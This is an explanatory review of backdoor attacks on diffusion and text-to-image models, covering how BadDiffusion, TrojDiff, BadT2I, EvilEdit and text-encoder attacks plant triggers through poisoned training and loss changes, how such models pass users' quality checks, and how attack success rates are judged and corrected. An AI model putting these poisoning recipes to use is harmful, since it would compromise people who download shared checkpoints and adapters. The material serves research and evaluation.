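# How backdoors in diffusion and text-to-image models are evaluated and compared

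## What is a backdoor in an image generator?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model while training or editing it. The behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On a clean input, which has no trigger, the model works as its users expect. The hidden behaviour is usually a wrong label in a classifier, and a picture or something inside a picture in an image generator. For example, a model that normally draws human faces might draw one particular cat whenever the trigger is present. The output the attacker chose is called the target.

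Most early backdoor research concerned classifiers. Salem and colleagues made the first backdoor attack on generative models, targeting autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, according to *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023), which introduced the BadT2I attack. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) extended backdoors to diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, with an attack called BadDiffusion.

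### How noise becomes an image

The developers of a diffusion model take training images, add random noise little by little until nothing of the picture is left, and train a neural network to undo the damage. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version, DDPM for short, that Chou and colleagues later attacked. If $x_0$ is the original image and $x_t$ its noisy version after $t$ steps, then

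$$q(x_t \mid x_0) = \mathcal{N}\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0,\ (1-\bar\alpha_t)\mathbf{I}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution, with its mean given first and its variance second, and $\mathbf{I}$ means that the noise is independent for each pixel. Step $s$ adds noise of variance $\beta_s$, which is fixed in advance, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the factors $1-\beta_s$ up to step $t$. Equivalently, $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is pure noise. Early on, $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the picture dominates. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps with $\beta$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, which leaves the original picture with a weight of about 0.006 at the end, so the result is practically pure noise.

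To train the network, the program randomly picks a training image, a step number $t$ and a noise sample. It mixes the image and noise in the proportions for that step, then passes the mixture $x_t$ and the step number to the network. The network outputs an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, and the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the noise it added.

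A procedure called the sampler then makes new pictures by going the other way. It draws $x_T$ from pure noise and, for each step from the last down to the first, computes

$$x_{t-1} = a_t\left(x_t - b_t\,\hat\epsilon\right) + \sigma_t z$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$, and the schedule fixes both weights: $b_t = \beta_t/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ and $a_t = 1/\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$. In words: subtract a portion of the predicted noise, rescale, and add a little fresh noise $z$ of strength $\sigma_t$ (none at the final step). The DDPM sampler has to take every step in order, which is slow. A later sampler, DDIM, skips steps and gains speed at some cost in quality, as Truong, Dang and Le (2024) explain in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*. The two share a training objective, so one trained network can run under either. This matters for backdoors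 because the person who downloads a model also picks the sampler, and an attack that works under DDPM need not work under DDIM.

BadDiffusion changes the noise that sampling starts from and leaves the sampler itself unchanged. The backdoored network still turns ordinary noise into ordinary images, but it also learns to turn noise centred on a trigger pattern into a target image. In the paper's main illustration, the network generates celebrity faces, the trigger is a pair of eyeglasses, and the target is a picture of a cat.

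### The parts of a text-to-image model

The 2020 DDPM is unconditional, meaning it takes no instructions. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion add other components around the denoising network, following the latent-diffusion design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2022).

A text encoder, in early versions of Stable Diffusion a model called CLIP, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The denoising network is typically a U-Net, a design that shrinks its input and then expands it again. It removes noise as before, but from a compressed version of the image called the latent. With a compression factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The prompt reaches the U-Net through cross-attention layers. In each of these, every position in the latent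 produces a query vector, every token produces a key and a value, and the layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values and $d$ is the length of a query. Each region of the picture thus draws most heavily on the tokens whose keys match its query. Once the denoising is finished, an image decoder expands the latent into pixels in a single pass.

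A backdoor can sit in the text encoder. In Rickrolling the Artist, an attack by Struppek and colleagues, the attacker retrains the encoder to give a prompt containing the trigger the vectors of a different prompt. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a Cyrillic "o", which looks just like the Latin letter. When the prompt "A dog on the bench" contains the Cyrillic letter, the model draws a bird on the bench. The denoising network is unchanged, but the encoder sends it what amounts to a request for a bird.

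Other attacks change the denoising network, the U-Net. *T2IShield* (2024) and *PEPPER* (2025), two papers on defences, both classify attacks by which component they change, and both put VillanDiffusion among the U-Net attacks. In VillanDiffusion, the attacker freezes the text encoder and alters the training loss, so the misbehaviour arises during denoising. EvilEdit also targets the U-Net. The location matters to users because replacing the text encoder with a clean copy removes a Rickrolling backdoor but not an EvilEdit one.

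An attacker could, in principle, also put a backdoor in the decoder. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, and Salem and colleagues had already backdoored autoencoders. But neither defence paper's scheme has a category for decoder attacks, and the attacks that researchers usually compare don't modify the decoder.

Among newer models, FLUX has two text encoders, Stable Diffusion 3 has three, and HiDream-I1 has four. Stable Diffusion 3 also uses a transformer in place of the U-Net. Chen and colleagues tampered with every possible subset of Stable Diffusion 3's encoders and found that the smallest subset needed for a reliable backdoor depended on the target. They also found that training add-on weights smaller than 0.2% of the encoders' parameters was enough for a reliable backdoor. Most earlier work on text encoders used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has only one, so it is unclear how far those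 results apply to newer models.

### Noise triggers and text triggers

A noise trigger is a pattern added to the random noise from which the model starts, so an attacker needs access to that noise to use it. A text trigger is a character, word or phrase in the prompt, so anyone who can write the prompt can use it.

Someone who types a prompt into a finished application doesn't control the starting noise, because the sampler draws it, and a pattern like the eyeglasses will not appear there by chance. Using a noise trigger therefore requires access to the sampling code or to an interface that accepts noise as input. Diffusion models also clean up blurry pictures and fill in missing regions. Whoever supplies the picture for these tasks can put a trigger in it, and Chou and colleagues include this in their threat model.

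With a text trigger, the user controls the input, so the attacker has to get the trigger into it. This could happen because people copy prompts from strangers, and prompt-rewriting tools can add odd characters that survive into the final text, according to the Stable Diffusion 3 study. The attacker may also be the user, someone who wants forbidden pictures from a model that looks harmless to everyone else. Or the trigger may be something people type anyway. The attack settings listed in *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) include both extremes. One version of BadT2I uses a zero-width space, which is invisible on the screen and which hardly anyone types on purpose, while EvilEdit uses "beautiful dog", which an honest user could easily type.

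### How a backdoored model reaches its user

Training a diffusion model from scratch is expensive, so developers commonly start from a checkpoint, a file of trained weights that someone else has published on a platform such as Hugging Face. Chou and colleagues assume this practice in their threat model. A user downloads a checkpoint, generates some images and computes a quality score such as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. If the score is as good as the uploader promised, the user adopts the model.

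The attacker also has two requirements. Images generated with the trigger must be close enough to the target, as measured by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between pixels, and images generated without the trigger must be as good as advertised. To meet these requirements, the attacker may alter the training data, change the loss, fine-tune someone else's clean model or train a new one. Chou and colleagues report that a poison rate of 5% (the share of training samples altered to plant the backdoor) and a few epochs of fine-tuning on a clean model were enough. The user's check cannot expose the backdoor because it computes FID on clean inputs, which don't contain the trigger.

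Adapters make the problem worse. An adapter of the common LoRA type (low-rank adaptation) stores, for each layer it modifies, two small matrices whose product the software adds to the original weights. The file is often between 2 and 200 megabytes, and people swap such files freely to get a particular character or style. VillanDiffusion, for one, puts its backdoor in a LoRA. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, describe how users of sharing sites like Civitai choose among adapters: by preview images, titles and ratings, with no practical means of inspecting what the weights do. The sites' own checks concentrate on the visible images and text. The volume is large, too. One case study that the paper cites put the number of LoRAs trained on Civitai at 868,069 a month. (Adapters on Civitai come with openly advertised "trigger words" that call up their style. Those are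 a feature, and have nothing to do with backdoors.)

Attacks differ in what the attacker is assumed to control. In BadDiffusion, the attacker runs the whole training process. In the Stable Diffusion 3 study, the attacker can change only the text encoders and has no access to their original training data. Truong and colleagues also point out that data developers gather from open sources may already contain poisoned samples, in which case the attacker never touches the model. An attack that requires only a few doctored images on the web is more worrying than one with the same success rate that requires control of the training loss.

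### What the attacker can ask for

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering nine attacks and four defences, distinguishes five types of target. In the table below, the beach and street examples are invented; the others come from published attacks.

| Target type | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed image | Noise carrying the eyeglasses pattern always yields the same cat picture (BadDiffusion) |
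| Patch | A prompt with a zero-width space yields the requested scene with a set image covering part of it (BadT2I) |
| Added object | A prompt for an empty beach yields the beach with a dog on it |
| Replaced object | A prompt containing "beautiful dog" yields a zebra where the dog should be (EvilEdit) |
| Added style | A prompt for a street yields the same street as an oil painting |

Some attacks have targets outside this list. TrojDiff, another noise-triggered attack, can also target a class of images. For example, the trigger might always produce a horse, but a different horse each time. In the February 2025 version of their benchmark, Lin and colleagues list TrojDiff only under fixed images, so their scheme doesn't cover its class targets. The Stable Diffusion 3 study adds action targets, where the right things appear but the interaction between them has changed.

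When the target is a fixed image, a pixel-by-pixel comparison can show whether the model produced it. The zebra has no such reference image, so a person, a classifier or a vision-language model has to judge whether the output shows a zebra.

### What an evaluation has to measure

Target fidelity is how closely triggered outputs match what the attacker wanted. Several papers, including BadDiffusion, call this "specificity", which is easy to confuse with a separate property described below. Utility is the quality of the model's outputs on clean inputs. The attacker cares about utility as much as the user does, because users who check the model won't adopt it if those outputs are poor.

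A backdoored model can do well on both counts and still activate when it shouldn't. Trigger specificity is how reliably the backdoor stays inactive when the exact trigger is absent. Ordinary utility tests can miss failures here because few of their inputs are close to the trigger. *PEPPER* describes attacks in which prompts with a wide range of meanings related to the trigger also produce the target. Such unintended activations would expose an attacker who wants harmful images to appear only for holders of a secret key, but they matter less to one who wants common keywords to produce propaganda. Chen and colleagues consider both attackers in their study of adapters.

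Finally, evaluations measure whether a defence detects the backdoor, reconstructs its trigger or removes it, and how much utility the model loses when the backdoor is removed. Each result applies only to the specific attack and defence tested. T2IShield, for example, fails against EvilEdit because it relies on a sign that, according to *PEPPER*, does not appear in that attack.

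## Why can the attack success rate used for classifiers not simply be carried over?

Researchers who study backdoored classifiers usually report an attack success rate (ASR). *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, defines it as the fraction of triggered inputs that the model misclassifies as the attacker's target label. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for test images from outside the target class, $\tau(x)$ for an image with the trigger added, and $y^*$ for the target label. Then

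$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(\tau(x_i)) = y^*\right]$$

where each term is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. If 1,000 pictures of cats, cars and ships carry the trigger and the classifier labels 970 of them "horse", the ASR for the target "horse" is 97%. Pictures of real horses stay out of the test because the classifier would probably label them "horse" anyway.

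The definition works because a classifier picks its answer from a fixed list, so nobody has to interpret the output. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark for backdoored classifiers, pairs the ASR with "robust accuracy", the share of triggered inputs that still get their original label. These two shares and the share that get any other label always add up to 100%. Such simple scoring makes very large comparisons practical, and *BackdoorBench* covers 8,000 evaluations across different attacks, defences, poison rates, models and datasets.

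### Pictures need a judge

An image generator doesn't choose from a fixed list of answers as a classifier does. Suppose an attacker wants dogs to become cats. Given a triggered prompt, the model might draw a cat next to the dog, an empty lawn, or an animal with a dog's body and a cat's ears. The hybrid is plausible, since *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* shows that the BadT2I trigger's influence on the picture is concentrated on the nose, whiskers and ears. Someone has to decide which of these pictures count as successes, because the formula above doesn't specify that.

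What counts as success also depends on the type of target. For a patch, the right pixels have to appear in the right place. For a replaced object, the tester must decide whether the old object has to be gone or whether the new one only has to be present. A style can be present faintly. Because the image depends on random starting noise as well as the prompt, the same triggered prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

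In practice, researchers replace the comparison of labels with a human or automatic judge that decides, for each picture, whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is then the share of pictures judged successful, so it reflects the judge's mistakes as well as the attack's performance.

### Where a classifier is a reasonable judge

If the target is a class of images, a natural way to measure success is to use a classifier trained on those classes. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) does this for a noise-triggered attack on two generators, one trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and one trained on CelebA, which contains celebrity faces. It sorts the faces into eight classes by three yes-or-no attributes: heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile. The targets were horses for the first generator and faces with all three attributes for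 the second. Another target, the handwritten digit 8, came from outside both datasets.

Chen, Song and Li also ran their judges on real test images of each target class, which gives a baseline for the scores. The table shows their results for the DDPM sampler. The two triggers were a Hello Kitty picture blended into the noise and a white square in the corner of the noise. The figures for the digit 8 come from the CIFAR-10 generator.

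| Target | Judge's accuracy over all classes | Real target images accepted | Outputs accepted, blended trigger | Outputs accepted, square trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 93.36% | 90.00% | 90.10% | 79.30% |
| Face with all three attributes | 80.24% | 89.62% | 96.90% | 92.40% |
| Handwritten 8 | 99.56% | 99.43% | 99.30% | 99.80% |

The judge is nearly perfect on the digit, so the ASR there closely reflects how often the attack succeeds. For horses, the judge rejects one real image in ten, so an attack that always produced horses as recognisable as real ones would score about 90%. The blended trigger already reaches that score. Much of the gap between the average over the two triggers, 84.70%, and 100% may therefore come from the judge's errors rather than from failures of the backdoor.

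### Correcting for the judge's errors

Let $s$ be the true share of triggered outputs that show the target. Let $a$ be the judge's hit rate, the share of genuine successes it accepts, and $b$ its false-alarm rate, the share of failures it wrongly accepts. The judge says yes to a fraction $a$ of the successes and a fraction $b$ of the failures, so the observed rate is

$$p = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

and solving for $s$ gives

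$$s = \frac{p-b}{a-b}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers. It applies equally well when the judge grades images.

For the horses, take $a = 0.90$ from the real test images and assume $b = 0.02$. The average ASR of 84.7% then becomes

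$$s = \frac{0.847-0.02}{0.90-0.02} \approx 0.94$$

So the attack may have succeeded about 94% of the time. The assumed value of $b$ hardly matters. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes, so an accuracy of 93.36% means 664 mistakes, of which 100 are missed horses. Even if the judge had labelled all the other 564 misclassified images "horse", $b$ would be 6.3% and $s$ would still be about 94%. $a$ matters much more, and it was estimated from only 1,000 images of real horses. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% margin for $s$ of about two percentage points either way, mostly because of uncertainty about the judge.

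With these error rates, the raw score is too low for any attack whose true success rate is above one in six and too high for any weaker attack. A more lenient judge raises this threshold. Lee and colleagues give an example with $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0.30$, where the raw score is too high for every true rate below 75%. With those values, an attack that never worked would score 30%.

### When the correction fails

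The CelebA faces break the formula. With the blended trigger, $p = 0.969$ and $a = 0.8962$. If $b$ is again 0.02, then

$$s = \frac{0.969-0.02}{0.8962-0.02} \approx 1.08$$

An attack can't succeed 108% of the time. Changing $b$ doesn't fix this, because the numerator is larger than the denominator whenever $p$ is larger than $a$. The value of $a$ must therefore be wrong. The judge accepts 89.62% of real faces in the target class, but it must accept a larger share of the generated ones.

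Lee and colleagues state that the judge's error rates must be the same on the images used to measure them and on the images under test. The proportion of successes may differ between the two sets, but a success must be equally easy to recognise in both. This assumption is plausible when both sets come from the same source, but it fails here because real photographs and generated pictures come from different sources.

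Chen, Song and Li conclude that the generated faces are easier to classify because they resemble the training images more closely than real test images do. A second measure in their paper supports this. Averaged over the two triggers, 83.40% of the triggered outputs fell within the region that the target class's training images occupy in a feature space, against 71.92% of the real test images. They present this resemblance as a strength of the attack. But *How good is my GAN?* (2018), a paper on evaluating image generators, warns that if a classifier does much better on generated images than on real validation images, the generator has overfitted and is memorising its training set.

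Lack of variety could have the same effect. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023), a study of images made with Stable Diffusion, found that classification accuracy can drop as the images become more diverse. If a backdoored model kept drawing much the same smiling face with makeup, its images would be easy to classify. Chen, Song and Li measured variety only for outputs without the trigger, so their results can't distinguish this explanation from their own.

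A score above the real-image baseline is still good evidence that the attack nearly always worked. If the judge recognised every generated face of the target class and $b$ were 0.02, $s$ would be 96.8%, and a lower hit rate would make $s$ higher. The score can't show that the triggered faces are more realistic or more varied than real ones, or that the attack works better on CelebA than on CIFAR-10.

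The same doubt applies to the corrected figure of 94% for horses, although it looks reasonable. If the judge recognised every generated horse, the measured 84.7% would correspond to a true rate of about 84%. If it recognised only 84.7% of them, the true rate would be 100%. The 94% is right only if the judge recognises generated horses as often as real ones, and nobody has checked that.

This is a bigger problem when researchers compare attacks. Suppose attack X succeeds 95% of the time, but its pictures are a little odd and the judge recognises only 85% of the successful ones. Attack Y succeeds 85% of the time, but its pictures are very clear and the judge recognises 98% of the successful ones. With $b = 0.02$ for both, X scores 80.9% and Y scores 83.6%. Correcting both with $a = 0.90$ gives 89.6% and 92.7%, so Y still scores higher although it succeeds less often. A correction that uses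 the same $a$ and $b$ for every attack stretches the gaps between their scores but can never change their order.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with language models answering exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's value of $a-b$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. A comparison there that used one set of error rates for both models confidently favoured the wrong one. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before using one set for both, and distrusting any comparison where they differ. Different attacks on image generators produce outputs that look at least as different as the two models' answers, so the advice seems to apply here too.

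### Judges for text-to-image attacks

Most text-triggered attacks don't target a class from a labelled dataset, so their developers had to find or build other ways to judge whether an attack succeeded. In their paper on the BackdoorDM benchmark, Lin and colleagues list two drawbacks of the existing methods.

BadT2I needed a separately trained classifier for each kind of target. The patch classifier was trained to tell photographs with the patch pasted on from unaltered ones. The object classifier was trained on photographs containing either the old object or the new one, and the style classifier on pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated with and without the style in the prompt. The reported accuracies are over 95% for patches and styles and over 90% for objects. Anyone who wants to test a new target has to train another classifier, and different teams will end up with different classifiers.

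The patch and object judges were also trained on photographs but used on generated pictures, so their accuracies may not carry over, just as in the CelebA case. The style judge's training data did include generated pictures. The object judge has a further problem. It was trained on photographs of only two animals, so it must assign every picture to one of them, even a picture that contains neither.

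The BadT2I paper concludes that text-to-image models are more vulnerable to patch backdoors, with an ASR of up to 98.8%, than to object and style backdoors, which reached 73% and 75.7%. Each figure comes from a different judge and a different definition of success. Judge error alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since correcting the 73% with $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0.10$ would raise it only to about 79%. It is less clear what the comparison means, because reproducing a preset patch and turning a motorbike into a bicycle are different tasks.

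The second drawback is that ready-made classifiers, which need no training, usually have labels that fit many targets badly. The labels tend to come from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog but no plain "dog", so a tester has to decide which labels count as the target. It includes the zebra that EvilEdit uses as a target, but has no label for an oil painting.

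The choice of judge can change the result a lot. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the same EvilEdit backdoor scored 37.1% with one judge and 61.1% with another. Recent papers also use different judges. Chen and colleagues' Stable Diffusion 3 study used fine-tuned classifiers for objects and styles and a question-answering model for other targets. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), which studies models carrying many backdoors at once, reports one ASR from an automatic score and another from human annotators. The human figure is based on 100 images per model, each seen by one annotator, so a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way even if the annotators made no mistakes.

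### The clean model's rate

Running the same test on a clean model, one without the backdoor, would reduce much of this uncertainty. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) does this for classifiers. It reports an "ASR-Baseline", the share of triggered images to which a clean classifier gives the target label. Neither TrojDiff nor BadT2I reports an equivalent for generators, and both leave the clean models' ASR cells blank in their results tables.

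For a text-to-image model, the test is easy to run. Give the clean model the same triggered prompts and the judge the resulting pictures. If the trigger means nothing to the clean model, a prompt for a dog yields a dog, and the share of these that the judge calls cats is $b$. It is also the most relevant estimate of $b$, because it comes from generated pictures of exactly the kind that a failed attack produces. If the clean model sometimes draws the target anyway, at a true rate $s_0$, its observed rate $p_0$ is still useful, since

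$$p - p_0 = (s - s_0)(a-b)$$

as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both models. The difference between the two scores is then the backdoor's real effect, shrunk by the judge's errors.

Another way to estimate $a$ is to prompt the clean model for a cat and measure how often the judge classifies the result as one. The estimate will be somewhat low if the clean model sometimes fails to draw what the prompt asks for, but at least it comes from generated pictures. BadT2I does something similar for the CLIP score, using a clean model's pictures for the target text as the ideal value, but doesn't do it for the ASR.

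Noise-triggered attacks are less convenient to evaluate because an unconditional model can't be prompted for a horse. A clean CIFAR-10 generator should draw one from ordinary noise about a tenth of the time, but this doesn't predict how often it will draw one from triggered noise. When Chen, Song and Li stopped their training after 20,000 steps, the ASR was 0%, and the model may not have been producing normal pictures from triggered noise at that stage. Evaluators therefore have to measure the clean model's rate on triggered noise, and they may have to label a sample of generated pictures by hand to find $a$.

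Some researchers use a different control, measuring how often the backdoored model produces the target without the trigger. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. This control helps find backdoors that activate without the trigger, but it doesn't replace a comparison with the clean model, because a high rate could come from either the backdoor or the judge's errors.

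An ASR for an image generator can therefore be interpreted only alongside the test for success, the judge that applied it, and a clean model's rate under the same conditions. An ASR of 66% for turning dogs into cats would be strong evidence of a backdoor if the clean model scored 2%, but much weaker evidence if it scored 40%.

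## How do BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion work, and what did they report?

Normal training teaches a network to turn ordinary noise into ordinary pictures. The attacker also wants it to turn noise carrying a trigger into the target. To do this, the attacker adds noise in a different way, starting at the target and ending at the triggered noise, and trains the network to reverse the process. BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion differ mostly in how they add this noise and how they remove the trigger during sampling.

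BadDiffusion and TrojDiff appeared at the CVPR conference in 2023, and each paper presents its attack as the first on diffusion models. BadDiffusion's team published VillanDiffusion later that year.

### BadDiffusion

To make a poisoned sample, Chou and colleagues stamp the trigger $g$ onto a training image $x$. A mask $M$ equals 1 on the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, so the stamped image is

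$$r = M \odot g + (1-M)\odot x$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In the eyeglasses example, $r$ is a celebrity photograph with glasses pasted on. If $y$ is the target image, its noisy version after $t$ steps is

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right) r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The first and last terms are the same as in ordinary training. The new middle term shifts the mean from the target to the stamped image as $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks. At the final step, almost nothing of the target remains, and $x'_t$ is the stamped image plus noise with standard deviation 1.

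A single step of this process adds the amount $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta_t})\,r$, and sampling has to take the same amount out again. But BadDiffusion keeps the ordinary DDPM sampler, which subtracts only $b_t\hat\epsilon$, a multiple of the network's noise estimate. The network therefore has to hide the correction inside that estimate. The loss has two parts, one for each kind of sample:

$$L = \begin{cases}\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2 & \text{for clean samples}\\[4pt] \left\|\epsilon + c_t\,r - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t)\right\|^2 & \text{for poisoned samples}\end{cases}\qquad c_t = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}{b_t}$$

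When the sampler multiplies the estimate by $b_t$, the extra $c_t r$ becomes exactly the amount of $r$ that the forward step added. With the usual noise schedule, $c_t$ is very close to half of $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. At the noisiest steps, the backdoored network outputs the noise plus about half of the stamped image, and this extra part shrinks to almost zero as the picture becomes clear.

To activate the backdoor, the attacker starts the sampler from noise centred on $g$. This differs slightly from training because the trigger is now surrounded by ordinary noise instead of a photograph.

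In most of the experiments, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a published CIFAR-10 generator for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). They tried two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, each 14 pixels wide on 32-by-32-pixel images. The five targets were the trigger's own pattern, the same pattern shifted, a corner pattern, a shoe and a hat. For each setting, they generated 10,000 images from triggered noise to compute the average MSE, and 10,000 from ordinary noise to compute the FID against the 50,000 training images. The fine-tuning results on CIFAR-10 are averages of three runs. The table gives the MSE range over all ten combinations of trigger and target, and each FID range over the five targets.

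| Poison rate | MSE to target | FID, grey box | FID, stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original generator) | 0.106–0.338 | 14.83 | 14.83 |
| 5% | 0.051–0.166 | 8.22–9.92 | 8.09–8.83 |
| 10% | 0.0026–0.0095 | 8.41–10.98 | 7.42–7.83 |
| 20% | 0.00001–0.0007 | 8.13–12.86 | 7.68–8.35 |
| 90% | 0.000002–0.00001 | 12.25–55.42 | 7.22–7.98 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that a 5% poison rate is sufficient in most of these settings, but this is true only if success is defined loosely. At 5%, the MSE is still between 30% and 68% of the clean generator's MSE against the same target. If each triggered output is either a good copy of the target or an unrelated picture, then between about a third and 70% of the outputs were copies. The MSE drops below 0.01 in every setting only when the poison rate reaches 10%, and near-perfect copies are typical only at 20% and above.

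Chou and colleagues got a different result when they trained networks from scratch for 400 epochs. With the grey box, the hat and a 5% poison rate, the MSE was 0.158 after fine-tuning but 0.000003 after training from scratch. The FID was worse, however, at 18.0 against 8.5. A 5% poison rate can therefore be enough for an attacker who trains for much longer and accepts poorer ordinary pictures.

The paper remarks that ten epochs of fine-tuning can be enough, but ten epochs gave an MSE below 0.001 only when half of the training samples were poisoned. In a run with the hat and a 20% poison rate, the MSE fell from 0.084 after ten epochs to 0.007 after twenty and 0.00001 after fifty. A larger trigger also helped. Widening the box from 14 to 18 pixels cut the MSE for the hat from 0.160 to 0.013. These runs appear to have used a 5% poison rate, because their results for the 14-pixel box closely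 match those at that rate.

The FID mostly improved, but the original generator is a poor baseline because it hadn't had the extra 50 epochs of training. The grey box trigger did the clearest damage at high poison rates, where the FID rose to 55 for one target. The stop sign trigger didn't cause a similar collapse, and Chou and colleagues suggest that simple triggers make training more likely to fail.

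They also tested the eyeglasses trigger and the cat target on CelebA-HQ, a set of 256 by 256 pixel celebrity faces. After 100 epochs at a 20% poison rate, the MSE fell from 0.385 to 0.0033 and the FID from 8.43 to 7.43. At a 50% poison rate, the MSE was 0.00002. When used to repair damaged pictures, a CIFAR-10 network with a 10% poison rate produced its target if the picture contained the trigger and still repaired pictures without the trigger.

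### TrojDiff

In TrojDiff, Chen and colleagues weaken the noise to make room for the trigger. Pixel values in a diffusion model run from −1 to 1, and they wanted the triggered noise to stay roughly on that scale. They blend a trigger image $\delta$ with noise in the proportions $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, so sampling starts from

$$\mathcal{N}(\mu,\ \gamma^2\mathbf{I}),\qquad \mu = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

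In the main experiments $\delta$ is a Hello Kitty picture and $\gamma$ is 0.6. The noisy version of a target $y$ after $t$ steps is

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\left(\mu + \gamma\,\epsilon\right)$$

Each step adds $k_t\mu$. Chen and colleagues compute $k_t$ numerically, step by step, but their condition on $k_t$ gives a direct formula: $k_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t} - \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$.

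The loss has no correction term. For clean and triggered samples alike, the network learns to report $\epsilon$ and nothing else. Something other than the network must then remove the trigger, and in TrojDiff it is the sampler. To activate the backdoor, the attacker replaces the ordinary DDPM rule with one that simplifies to

$$x_{t-1} = a_t\left(x_t - \gamma\, b_t\,\hat\epsilon - k_t\,\mu\right) + \gamma\,\sigma_t z$$

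Unlike the ordinary rule, this one subtracts $k_t\mu$ at every step and multiplies both noise terms by $\gamma$. Chen and colleagues derive a matching rule for DDIM. Users who sample normally never run this rule or its DDIM counterpart.

This makes the threat harder to picture than BadDiffusion's. An attacker who activates TrojDiff needs the trigger, the starting noise and control of the sampling code. But anyone who controls a service's sampling code could make it return any picture, even without a backdoor in the weights. TrojDiff's results are therefore better evidence of what a network can store than of what an outsider could make a deployed model do.

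TrojDiff uses three kinds of target: a class in the generator's training data (such as horses), a class from outside that data (the digit 8), and a single image (a picture of Mickey Mouse). For the first kind, the training program uses the horses in each batch twice, once with ordinary noise and once with triggered noise. Horses make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so about one training sample in eleven carries the trigger.

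For the digit and Mickey Mouse, every training step adds a separate batch of target images. The paper describes these batches as 50% and 10% smaller than the ordinary batch, respectively. Its stated reason is that a whole class is harder to learn than one picture, which would better fit batches that are 50% and 10% of the ordinary size. For Mickey Mouse, triggered samples make up 47% of the training samples if the batch is 10% smaller, and 9% if it is 10% of the ordinary size.

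For the other trigger, the white square, $\gamma$ is 1 outside the square, which leaves ordinary noise, and 0.1 inside it. Chen and colleagues couldn't set the inner value to 0, which would make the square completely white. When they tried, the MSE for Mickey Mouse on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.000015 to 0.0024, and a grey patch kept appearing in the corner of the pictures in the attack that used the digit as its target. They attribute this to the lack of randomness in the square's starting pixels, which leaves the network nothing to turn into varied outputs.

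Chen and colleagues fine-tuned published generators for CIFAR-10 and for CelebA faces at 64 by 64 pixels, each for 100,000 steps. They then generated 50,000 images from ordinary noise and 10,000 from triggered noise. The table gives the MSE for the Mickey Mouse target.

| Generator and sampler | Blended trigger | Square trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDPM | 0.000010 | 0.000015 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 0.000022 | 0.000058 |
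| CelebA, DDPM | 0.000010 | 0.00027 |
| CelebA, DDIM | 0.00011 | 0.00060 |

These are nearly exact copies. With DDPM on CIFAR-10, images generated from ordinary noise had an average FID at most 0.20 higher than those from a clean model with similar extra training.

The class targets also worked under DDIM, with success rates close to those under DDPM. For the digit 8 on CIFAR-10, the classifier accepted 98% of the outputs, only slightly fewer than under DDPM. However, fewer outputs closely resembled the real training eights, as the share that fell within their region of feature space dropped from 75% to 65%.

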